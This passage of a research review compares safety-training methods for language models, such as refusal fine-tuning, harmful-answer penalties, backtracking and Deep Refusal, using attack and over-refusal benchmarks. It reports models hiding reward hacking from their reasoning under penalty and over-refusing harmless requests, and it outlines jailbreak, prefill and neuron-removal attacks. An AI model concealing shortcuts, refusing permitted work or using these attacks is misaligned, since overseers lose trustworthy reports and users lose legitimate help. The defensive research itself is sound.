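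The gain in recognition may also be overstated, because the same judge identified these sentences during training and evaluation. The judge agreed with human ratings 95% of the time, but a model trained with it could learn to write sentences that the judge accepts. The model may also write a warning at the start of its reasoning without using that warning to decide on the answer.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

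Google found that putting pressure on a model's reasoning during training can cause problems. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

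During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of related terms. But signs of shortcut-taking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

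This can happen because the penalty applies only to shortcuts the model mentions. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because it sometimes fails, and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 0.5. A successful shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes the model less likely to take shortcuts openly, but taking one silently still earns the most.

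Google also examined a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general way to separate such causes by measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common.

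Dragan and Popa cite the incident to show why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. SARA takes the opposite risk by rewarding particular statements in the reasoning. Its separate reward for safe answers provides some protection, but the Google result is a good reason to test whether the model's answers depend on the statements it has learned to write. Google's report also lists safeguards outside training, including checks while the model is in use, monitoring after launch and account restrictions.

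The behaviour in the Google run was shortcut-taking, so the figures do not show how often a penalty on reasoning would hide harmful intentions. Penalising a harmful answer also differs from penalising a description of a shortcut. A chatbot's dangerous instructions are the harmful conduct, so removing the text removes that harm, but when a model acts through software tools, a penalty on what it writes about its actions may leave the actions unchanged.

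A penalty on conduct can fail too if the judge misses some violations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that RL favours violations whenever their expected reward after penalties exceeds the reward for following the rules. For example, if a violation earns one extra point and detection subtracts five, violations raise expected reward when the judge catches 10% of them but not when it catches 30%. Further training could also lower the detection rate by teaching the model to evade the judge. Baum's argument is theoretical and concerns models that carry out tasks, but it also applies to harmful answers if a model can make them more useful to the user without making them easier for the judge to recognise.

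## Comparison with training on safe answers alone

Penalizing harmful answers can make a model safer and still be unnecessary, if supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone would have made it just as safe. To test this, researchers have to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one is also trained with a penalty on harmful answers.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both copies should start from the same model and be trained on the same requests, safe answers and harmless data, for the same number of updates at the same learning rate. Small differences in training can determine the result. In the Red-Instruct experiment, for example, the copy trained with harmful data also got extra training steps, which may be as good an explanation for its weak resistance to attack as the penalty is.

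Researchers usually tune the strength of their own penalty until it works, and they should tune the strength of the control's refusal training just as carefully. If the SFT copy still answers requests it was just trained to refuse, the experiment compares a fully trained model with an undertrained one.

The researchers should test both copies of the model on requests that neither has seen, since a model can memorise refusals. They should disguise some of the harmful requests, because most chat models already refuse openly harmful ones. They should also measure over-refusal and general ability. The most informative comparison is between two copies that refuse the same number of harmless requests.

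### The ripple-effect study

The largest comparison of this kind is in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, a paper from Tsinghua University. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model that unlearns some harmful answers also loses others it never saw in training, which they call a ripple effect. They randomly split 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer, and people checked both. The training data also included 1,000 harmless dialogues, but no jailbreaks.

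The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained under seven conditions. The "undefended" models were trained only on the harmless dialogues. The other six conditions used SFT on the refusals, DPO with a large or a small β, Safe Unlearning, or one of two methods that alter the model's internal representations.

Safe Unlearning minimises a weighted sum of the three losses described earlier: the NPO-type penalty and the SFT losses on refusals and harmless dialogues. Removing the penalty leaves the SFT condition, so comparing the two tests the effect of the penalty.

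The other two methods, RMU and Circuit Breaker, act on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. RMU pushes the hidden states of harmful text towards a fixed random vector. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Circuit Breaker, which pushes the hidden states of harmful text away from the original model's until the two are at right angles. Its loss is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values set to zero. Both methods also keep the hidden states of harmless text close to the original model's. Neither needs a loss that teaches refusal, and a model trained with Circuit Breaker often responds to a jailbreak with nonsense.

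The table shows the results for the 100 unseen requests. In the "jailbreak" columns, the attacker disguised each request using ten hand-written jailbreaks. In the "opening" columns, the attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer. The over-refusal columns give the share of 250 harmless but alarming-looking requests from the XSTest benchmark that each model refused.

| Training | Mistral: jailbreak | Mistral: opening | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: jailbreak | Llama: opening | Llama: over-refusal |
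|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.2% | 92% | 2.8% | 67.8% | 87% | 4.0% |
| SFT on refusals | 27.3% | 85% | 5.6% | 54.3% | 88% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 7.7% | 0% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 12% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0.4% | 0% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 3% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 0% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 29.6% |

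Every method that used harmful answers beat SFT on both attacks. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, although each row comes from a single training run.

SFT barely changed the perplexity of the harmful answers. On Mistral, it was 1.84 in the undefended model, 1.96 after SFT and about 760,000 after Safe Unlearning. The first two figures correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.54 and 0.51. Over 100 tokens, that small difference makes an answer about 550 times less likely. If most of the change fell on the first few words, where a refusal and a harmful answer differ, the rest of the answer would be about as likely as before. That would explain why SFT gave almost no protection once the attacker had supplied those words.

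Neither model lost much general ability. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell by at most 1.6 points, and conversation scores stayed about the same or rose. An appendix repeats the main comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the largest, jailbreaks succeeded 42.7% of the time in the undefended model, 22.9% after SFT and 0.2% after Safe Unlearning, so the effect did not shrink with size, at least up to 32 billion parameters. The appendix does not report over-refusal, which was the main drawback on Llama.

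### How good was the control?

The SFT copy was trained on the same requests, refusals and dialogues as the Safe Unlearning copy, for the same number of passes through the data. This makes it a good control by most of the standards above, and a better one than those in the other large studies.

But the SFT was too weak to make the models reliably refuse even the requests it covered. After four passes, the Llama model still gave harmful answers to 16 of the 100 plain requests it had been trained to refuse, compared with 20 for the undefended model. Mistral still gave harmful answers to 25. Safe Unlearning brought both figures to zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't report the weights on the losses, so the refusals may even have had more weight in Safe Unlearning than in SFT. The Llama model's over-refusal rate was only 4.4%, so its refusal training could have been much stronger.

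The loss ablation in Appendix E shows that the penalty needs both SFT losses alongside it. But the appendix gives no attack success rates for the reduced versions, so the ablation can't show how much protection the penalty provides by itself.

Stronger SFT would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SFT on refusals until three older models, with 6 or 7 billion parameters, gave no harmful answers to plain training requests. Jailbreaks of the same requests still succeeded 30% to 57% of the time.

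### Why the effect spreads to unseen requests

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities among harmful answers. They argue that a jailbreak can make a request unrecognisable while the answer it produces stays much the same. SFT teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests, so it fails when a request is well disguised. A penalty targets the answer, which changes little. Harmful answers to different requests also share steps and stock phrases, such as using false identity documents or opening with "Here's a plan".

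They support this with a two-dimensional plot of the model's hidden states. Disguised requests are far from plain ones, while harmful answers form a cluster separate from harmless answers. The token probabilities are consistent with this. In an answer to one unseen request, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

The argument depends on the model representing a harmful answer the same way after a disguised request as after a plain one. This is the part of the argument that most needs support, but the picture can't show whether it is true, because the researchers replaced the request with an empty string when they computed the hidden states of the answers.

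Some of their own figures also suggest that the penalty helps the model recognize dangerous requests. After an unseen dangerous request, the probability of starting the answer with "Here" fell from 0.23 to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. After a question about business etiquette in Japan, it barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The model has written nothing at that point, so only the request can account for the difference. The penalty seems to make the model more likely to treat a request as dangerous, and also less likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started one.

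They also argue that thorough unlearning is critical, since the methods with the highest perplexity on harmful answers tended to resist attacks best, but perplexity predicts resistance only loosely. On Mistral, harmful answers had a perplexity of 4,580 after RMU and only 40 after DPO with a large β, yet the DPO model resisted hand-written jailbreaks better. On Llama, the same DPO setting left perplexity at 2.2, against 1.74 for SFT, and cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer from 88% to 12%. Making harmful answers modestly less likely in the right places evidently provides most of the protection.

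The unseen requests were also not very different from the training requests. Randomly splitting one benchmark puts similar crimes in both halves, and the same uncensored model wrote all the harmful answers used to measure perplexity. The paper's title refers to generalization from theft to bomb-making, but testing that would require leaving whole categories of harm out of training.

An experiment in *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the explanation. It applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples while training four small models (1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families) on medical instructions. Plain harmful requests then failed every time, but disguised ones still succeeded 21% to 42% of the time. On the largest model, disguised requests worked almost as well as after medical training alone. The researchers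 mapped the hidden states and found that disguising harmful requests moved them towards the region of ordinary ones, and some escaped the penalty.

This experiment doesn't refute the ripple effect, because gradient ascent lacks the fading weight of NPO and this version included no refusals. DPO, which also trained on safe answers, left lower jailbreak rates on all four models, though the rates were still 20% to 29% on the two OLMo models. The experiment does show that using 400 times as many harmful examples doesn't guarantee any spread to disguised requests, so the ripple effect came from more than the penalty on harmful text.

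Sasaki and colleagues' own method instead makes the model uncertain about everything except a chosen subject, and returns a fixed refusal when the model is too uncertain. With this method, jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in the medical setting. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%, so the method suits a specialised medical tool better than a general assistant.

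### Requests that resist unlearning

If the shared-answer explanation is right, a penalty should work poorly where harmful answers have little in common, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that it did. The most successful attack in their tests, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite a request until it works. After Safe Unlearning, it still succeeded for 26% of unseen requests on Mistral and 15% on Llama. The failures were often on open-ended requests, such as one for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated. Misleading arguments can vary far more than bomb instructions, which involve similar materials and steps.

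The trained Llama model was also attacked with 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 16 categories of risk, to find other weak spots. Some failures involved harms that the request doesn't state, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality. Others depended on context or policy. For example, a question about building a chemical sprayer could come from a farmer or from someone planning an attack. Such cases don't stem from a particular piece of harmful text, so a developer can't expect a penalty on harmful text to remove them.

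To check whether the models had lost useful knowledge, the researchers also wrote 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned answers, such as how a city's water supply works. The Llama model gave useful answers to 97% of them and the Mistral model to 99%. The researchers left a systematic test of lost knowledge, and tests of many other models and attacks, to future work.

### The price in refused requests

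Safe Unlearning made Llama refuse 74 of the 250 harmless XSTest requests, compared with 11 after SFT. Mistral refused 18, compared with 14 after SFT, with a similar gain in safety. The same recipe can evidently make one model refuse many more harmless requests while barely affecting another, and the reason is hard to tell without the loss weights.

Over-refusal can also occur without penalties. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two models refused more harmless requests framed like jailbreaks after safety fine-tuning on requests with similar framing. These refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 14–22% to 90–94% on the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model also refused more ordinary harmless requests, with refusals rising from 4.5% to 32–36%.

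The cause seems to be that training on one request affects how the model responds to others. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a training step on a harmful request also raises the model's preference for refusing a borderline harmless one, because training on either request changes the parameters in overlapping directions.

Suppose, for example, that two numbers describe each request, one for alarming words and one for a harmful aim. A request for help with a killing is (1, 1), a question about killing a computer process is (1, 0), and a recipe is (0, 0). The model's tendency to refuse is a weighted sum of the two numbers, and both weights start at zero. One training step towards refusing the first request adds 1 to each weight, so the tendency to refuse becomes 2 for the killing, 1 for the computer process and 0 for the recipe. A second step,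 towards answering the computer question, subtracts 1 from the weight for alarming words. The tendencies become 1, 0 and 0, so the model now tends to refuse only the harmful request.

The harmless dialogues in the ripple-effect study were mostly plain requests, such as asking for a recipe, so the models didn't learn from them how to handle alarming words in harmless requests. A developer can fix this by adding harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers, whether or not the training also penalizes harmful answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal* also removes the part of those helpful answers' gradients that overlaps with the directions associated with refusal.

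Circuit Breaker's 5.2% over-refusal rate on Llama may be misleading. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their harmless training data, so if the Tsinghua team kept that data, the rate partly reflects training on the test questions. The team probably didn't keep it, since they describe the same 1,000 dialogues for every method, and Circuit Breaker refused more than Safe Unlearning did on Mistral. Even so, the rate could miss some failures, because a model that answers a harmless question with nonsense might not count as refusing it.

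If the 5.2% figure is correct, it is the best evidence that a strong negative signal doesn't have to make a model refuse much more often. DPO-type penalties did worse in both the Tsinghua study and the experiments on eight models in *Suan*.

### Adding a penalty to better refusal training

In the cleanest test of the penalty alone, its effect was much smaller. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) strengthened the SFT control by adding recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the opening words of a harmful answer. Their method, DOOR, uses the same examples and adds the NPO penalty on harmful answers. The control and DOOR models were both also trained on ordinary instructions.

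| | Llama-3-8B: original | Llama-3-8B: SFT | Llama-3-8B: DOOR | Gemma-2-2B: original | Gemma-2-2B: SFT | Gemma-2-2B: DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 34.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Disguised text (AutoDAN) | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Several turns of conversation | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
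| XSTest refusals | 40.9% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 40.7% |

When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the improved SFT accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The penalty helped most against GCG, which appends a string of tokens found by automated search, and lowered its success rate by 5 points on both models. It made no consistent difference when the attacker worked up to the request over several turns. XSTest refusals rose by about one point. These refusal rates start at around 41%, so Zhao and colleagues must have counted refusals differently from the Tsinghua team, and the rates can be safely compared only within the table.

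In the ripple-effect results, SFT failed 85% to 88% of the time when supplied with the opening of a harmful answer, but its training had included no examples of how to respond after one. Including a few harmful words in the training input fixes most of that failure without penalising harmful text. The control in this experiment also uses the openings of harmful answers, so it is not quite training on safe answers alone. It separates the benefit of penalising harmful text from the benefit of showing it to the model.

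Zhao and colleagues also tracked each method over ten passes through the data. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first pass, but over-refusal often kept falling until the last. A comparison after one or two passes could therefore overstate how much over-refusal either method causes.

### SafeLLM and a rerun from 2026

SafeLLM uses harmful answers without a training loss of the usual kind. After a classifier and the model itself have judged an answer harmful, the method works in four steps:

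1. It estimates how much the model's feedforward layers, which store much of its knowledge, contributed to each token.
2. It picks the token with the largest harmful contribution.
3. It switches off each layer in turn to find the one that most affects that token's probability.
4. It calculates a change to that layer's weights that breaks the link to the token, subject to a limit on how much the layer's response to harmless text may change.

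SafeLLM reduced successful jailbreaks on unseen requests far more than SFT did. Attacks on Vicuna-7B worked 79.7% of the time before training, 66.1% after SFT, 21.9% after DPO and 6.2% after SafeLLM. SFT lowered the perplexity of harmful answers to these requests from 16.7 to 14.2, making them slightly more likely. This agrees with the Tsinghua finding that refusal training does not remove the harmful answers from the model.

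The study is weak evidence beyond that. Li and colleagues don't describe the data or the number of steps used for SFT, and they didn't test over-refusal. They write that SafeLLM had the lowest attack success rate in every case, but their results show a lower rate for Safe Unlearning on Llama 2 (6.9% against 7.9%). They also report that GPT-J, a 2021 model without chat training, wins 92% of comparisons on AlpacaEval before any further training, which is hard to believe.

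In a more recent rerun, *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) found neither Safe Unlearning nor RSFT clearly better. RSFT repeatedly trains a model to refuse the attacks that succeed against it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RSFT was slightly better against GCG, and Safe Unlearning was better on one of two AutoDAN tests. On a large mixture of newer jailbreaks, the original model failed 16.4% of the time, RSFT 15.1% and Safe Unlearning 15.7%, so neither method helped much. Safe Unlearning refused slightly fewer harmless requests than RSFT (5.4% versus 6.0%) and kept a higher conversation score (7.82 versus 7.51).

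RSFT had the advantage of training on attacks, which Safe Unlearning normally doesn't use, and Wang and colleagues give no details of the data for either method. Still, the rerun shows that refusal training can match a penalty when it includes disguised requests. Over-refusal in the rerun was also much lower than the 29.6% in the Tsinghua study, which used a closely related model. Even these 2026 experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025, so we can't tell from them what a penalty would add to a current model.

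### The direct comparisons side by side

The largest gains in this report come from studies with weak or poorly described controls, and the smallest from the study with the strongest control. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for SFT and the second is for the version with the added negative signal. "Jailbreaks" refers to attack success rates.

| Method and model | What the negative signal added | What it cost | Was the control fair? |
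|---|---|---|---|
| PT-ALIGN, LLaMA2-13B | Harm score 0.43 → 0.30 | No visible loss; over-refusal in conversation untested | Mostly, but the penalty's weight was tuned on a test used for the comparison |
| Red-Instruct, Vicuna-7B | Harmless choices 70.7% → 81.0%, but jailbreaks 76.5% → 85.5% | Over 1.5 points on MMLU | No: extra steps at twice the learning rate |
| D2O, Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness score −1.44 → −4.27 | No loss of helpfulness; over-refusal untested | Partly: same source of safe answers, but judged by reward scores |
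| Mistake analysis, Alpaca-7B | Harmless replies 63.0% → 72.4% | No loss of helpfulness; over-refusal untested | Unclear: SFT may not have had the reminder to be harmless |
| Mistake analysis, ChatGLM-6B | Harmless replies under misleading instructions 77.2% → 85.3% | Over-refusal untested | Unclear for the same reason, and only 136 requests |
| Safe Unlearning, Mistral-7B | Jailbreaks 27.3% → 1.7% | Over-refusal 5.6% → 7.2% | Mostly, but SFT was too weak |
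| Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks 54.3% → 0.8% | Over-refusal 4.4% → 29.6% | Mostly, but SFT was too weak |
| Safe Unlearning, Qwen2.5-32B | Jailbreaks 22.9% → 0.2% | Over-refusal untested | Probably as for Llama |
| SafeLLM, Vicuna-7B | Jailbreaks 66.1% → 6.2% | Over-refusal untested | Unclear: SFT data and steps missing |
| DOOR, Llama-3-8B | GCG attacks 14.3% → 9.3% | XSTest refusals 39.6% → 40.7% | Yes, though SFT also saw harmful openings |
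| DOOR, Gemma-2-2B | GCG attacks 15.6% → 10.6% | XSTest refusals 40.0% → 40.7% | Yes, with the same qualification |
| Safe Unlearning against RSFT, Llama-3-8B | Mixed jailbreaks 15.1% → 15.7% | None: over-refusal 6.0% → 5.4% | No: only RSFT was designed to train on attacks |

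## How well the training holds under attack and later changes

A developer who has trained a model against harmful answers might claim that the model rarely gives them in ordinary use, that it resists being pushed into them, or that it no longer has the knowledge to write them. Papers often fail to separate these claims, but each needs its own evidence. Researchers test the first with plain harmful requests and the second with attacks. To test the third, they question the model on the subject, then switch off some of its parts or train it further to see whether the ability returns.

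A model that rarely gives harmful answers can still fail the other tests. If training cuts the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.6 to 0.0006 and changes nothing else, every harmful answer that begins with "Sure" becomes a thousand times less likely. But once an answer has begun with "Sure", the rest is exactly as likely as before.

### Why refusals govern only the first tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with its base model. On harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. The base model answered 68.6% of 330 harmful requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Because the base model could already continue a refusal, safety training could do well on ordinary tests just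 by making the opening likely. The chat model gave no harmful answers to plain requests. When its reply had to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with the first forty tokens, 57.0% of the time.

Part of the reason is that people who write safe answers for the training data don't start them with a harmful passage, so SFT never covers that situation. Reinforcement learning doesn't cover it either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never samples the harmful openings that would earn a penalty.

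Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has taken. SFT raises the score of a target token by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later token 0.95, SFT raises their scores by 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. They prove that when later tokens are nearly certain, both SFT and DPO barely change the model's predictions for them.

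The proof depends on an idealised assumption. In the two base models measured, the probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, which still leaves a push of about half the maximum. The proof also assumes a limit on the total amount of training. Longer training with DPO evidently affects later parts of the answer, since it gave far more protection against supplied openings than SFT did in the ripple-effect study. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages extends the effect further. At positions 20 to 100 of the answer, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version.

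The unlikelihood loss should be less prone to the problem, although the proof does not cover it. Its push on each token equals p, the token's probability, so it is strongest on the predictable later tokens of a harmful answer.

### Starting badly and turning back

Qi and colleagues addressed this by using harmful text as context. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the model's reply began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and they trained the model to continue with the refusal. In the other half, the refusal came straight after the request. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

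After this training, the Llama 2 chat model continued a harmful answer from its first five tokens 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and from its first forty tokens 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The training also partly protected the model against attacks it had not covered. The success rate of GCG, the automated search for a disruptive string, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

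These results compare the trained model with the original, so they don't separate recovery examples from extra refusal training. Lyu and colleagues made that comparison with the same chat model and the same safety data. They also tested a harder case, in which a harmful passage appears partway through a refusal. Their own method trains on such cases:

1. The software cuts the refusal at 32 random positions and adds a 50-token harmful passage at each.
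2. It scores each position by how much more likely the model finds the rest of the harmful answer than a fresh refusal.
3. It runs SFT on the refusal from the position with the highest score, where the model is most inclined to continue harmfully.

The table shows how often each version of Llama 2 continued harmfully, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Training | Passage at the start: 25 | Passage at the start: 100 | Passage inside a refusal: 25 | Passage inside a refusal: 100 |
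|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Plain refusal training gave almost no protection, so the gain comes from the harmful context rather than extra practice at refusing. No version penalised the harmful text. Each kind of recovery training worked best in the situation it covered. Gemma-2-9B failed more often against harmful openings when trained to recover inside refusals (13.8% and 29.2% for the two lengths) than when trained to recover from the start (7.1% and 22.6%). A developer would probably want both kinds of example. Both tests assume that an attacker can write part of the model's reply, which anyone who runs an open model can do.

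### Backtracking

A model that recovers in this way leaves the harmful opening in its reply. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead gave models a special reset token. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it, but the model can still see the earlier text while it writes its new answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, a safety classifier finds an opening of a harmful answer that is already unsafe, and SFT teaches the model to follow it with the reset token and a safe answer. The loss excludes the harmful opening so that the model does not learn to write it. The second stage uses DPO on two kinds of pair. In the first kind, the preferred answer is a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected answer is the full harmful answer. The shared opening cancels out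 of the DPO loss, so the loss acts only on the choice between resetting and continuing. In the second kind, the rejected answer resets after a safe opening and then gives a harmful answer, which discourages needless resets.

The table shows the share of unsafe replies to 1,033 harmful requests. Neither base model had prior safety training, and the ordinary and backtracking versions were trained on the same data.

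| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Backtracking SFT | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Backtracking SFT and DPO | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Ordinary DPO, which penalised the harmful answers, did not improve on SFT here. The harmful answers became useful when DPO trained the model to abandon them, or "reset". Llama reset on only 0.2% of the requests after SFT alone and on 49.9% after DPO.

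The models trained to reset did so far more often than the ordinary models gave unsafe answers, so many resets probably followed harmless openings. On these requests, resetting delayed the first visible word by about a second and reduced useful output by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

Backtracking also helped under attack. Attacks that supplied the start of the model's answer succeeded 85.0% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% against the backtracking one. The success rate of GCG fell from 62.5% to 16.5%, and that of AutoDAN, which disguises requests in fluent text, fell from 84.0% to 37.0%. An attack designed to prevent resets succeeded 21.0% of the time. Repeated attempts remained a problem. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each request, the backtracking model gave at least one unsafe answer for 16% of requests, compared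 with 66% for the ordinary model.

All these figures assume that the developer runs the model and controls the reset token. The model still writes some harmful text before deleting it, so backtracking is evidence that the model resists attacks, not that it has lost the harmful knowledge.

Later backtracking methods delete less of the response. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model replaces only the unsafe passage, since restarting several pages over one toxic sentence is wasteful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far to go back.

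### Deep Refusal

Recovery examples simulate an attack on the text of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Deep Refusal, a method that also simulates an attack on the model's internal signals. Earlier research found that refusals depend heavily on one direction in a model's hidden states. Suppressing the part of the hidden states along this direction tends to make the model comply. Xie and colleagues suppressed it at random layers and tokens while running SFT on refusals, so the model had to learn to refuse without the usual signal. Some training examples also began with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

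The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The models in the last three columns were trained on the same data, apart from the harmful openings.

| Attack | Original | Plain refusals | With harmful openings | Deep Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 24.0% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
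| Refusal signal suppressed | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |

Recovery examples stopped attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer, but they helped much less against other attacks. Suppressing the refusal signal during training closed most of that gap, but the training still needed harmful openings. When these were left out, supplied-opening attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time and GCG attacks 50.0%.

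Deep Refusal achieved this without directly lowering the probability of harmful answers, since it trained only with SFT on safe or ordinary replies. But the results varied between models. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and suppressing the refusal signal still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2. Llama 3's conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Its over-refusal rate was 28.5%, compared with 20.0% for the same training without suppression and 49.5% when the software suppressed the signal everywhere.

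### W-DOOR

W-DOOR extends DOOR, a method by Zhao, Cai and colleagues that combines SFT on recovery examples with an NPO penalty on harmful answers. They designed both methods to fix a weakness in DPO, whose training pressure toward the refusal weakens as the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer widens, even if the refusal is still improbable. In DOOR, this pressure weakens only as the refusal's probability approaches 1.

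W-DOOR then gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for turning back, such as "Sorry" or "However". Each token's weight is

(p* / p_ref)^(1/τ),

where p* is its probability under a model that already has safety training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and τ is a constant that controls how much the weights vary. With τ = 1, a "However" with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 gets a weight of 6, while a word that both models find equally likely gets a weight of 1. The safety-trained model can come from DPO, so W-DOOR uses DPO to find the important tokens but not to set the strength of the final training.

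A later comparison tested W-DOOR against attacks that neither part of its loss targets.

### When someone removes the parts that refuse

Anyone who can download a model can also alter it. Several studies have found that refusals depend largely on a small share of a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers. Switching off these neurons can make the model comply with harmful requests while leaving its general ability almost intact.

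Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to spread refusal over more of the model. They identify the neurons that matter most for refusing, then switch them off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the rest of the model with DPO on 1,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. At the end, they switch all the neurons back on, so the finished model has both its original refusal mechanism and whatever it learned during training to replace it.

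For the Llama 3 chat model, the table compares the result with Deep Refusal and Circuit Breaker, which pushes the hidden states of harmful text away from their original values. The disguised requests are 440 harmful requests, each rewritten in ten ways, such as role play or appeals to authority. The next three rows show how harmful the replies to 313 harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike are procedures for removing neurons.

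| | Undefended | Deep Refusal | Circuit Breaker | Addition by Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests that succeeded | 48% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Neurons removed (TwinBreak) | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Neurons removed (NeuroStrike) | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Refusal signal suppressed | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 48% | 4% | 1% |

Circuit Breaker did best on disguised requests. It withstood one of the two neuron-removal tests but almost completely failed the other. A model can therefore resist disguised requests well even when its safety depends on a few removable neurons.

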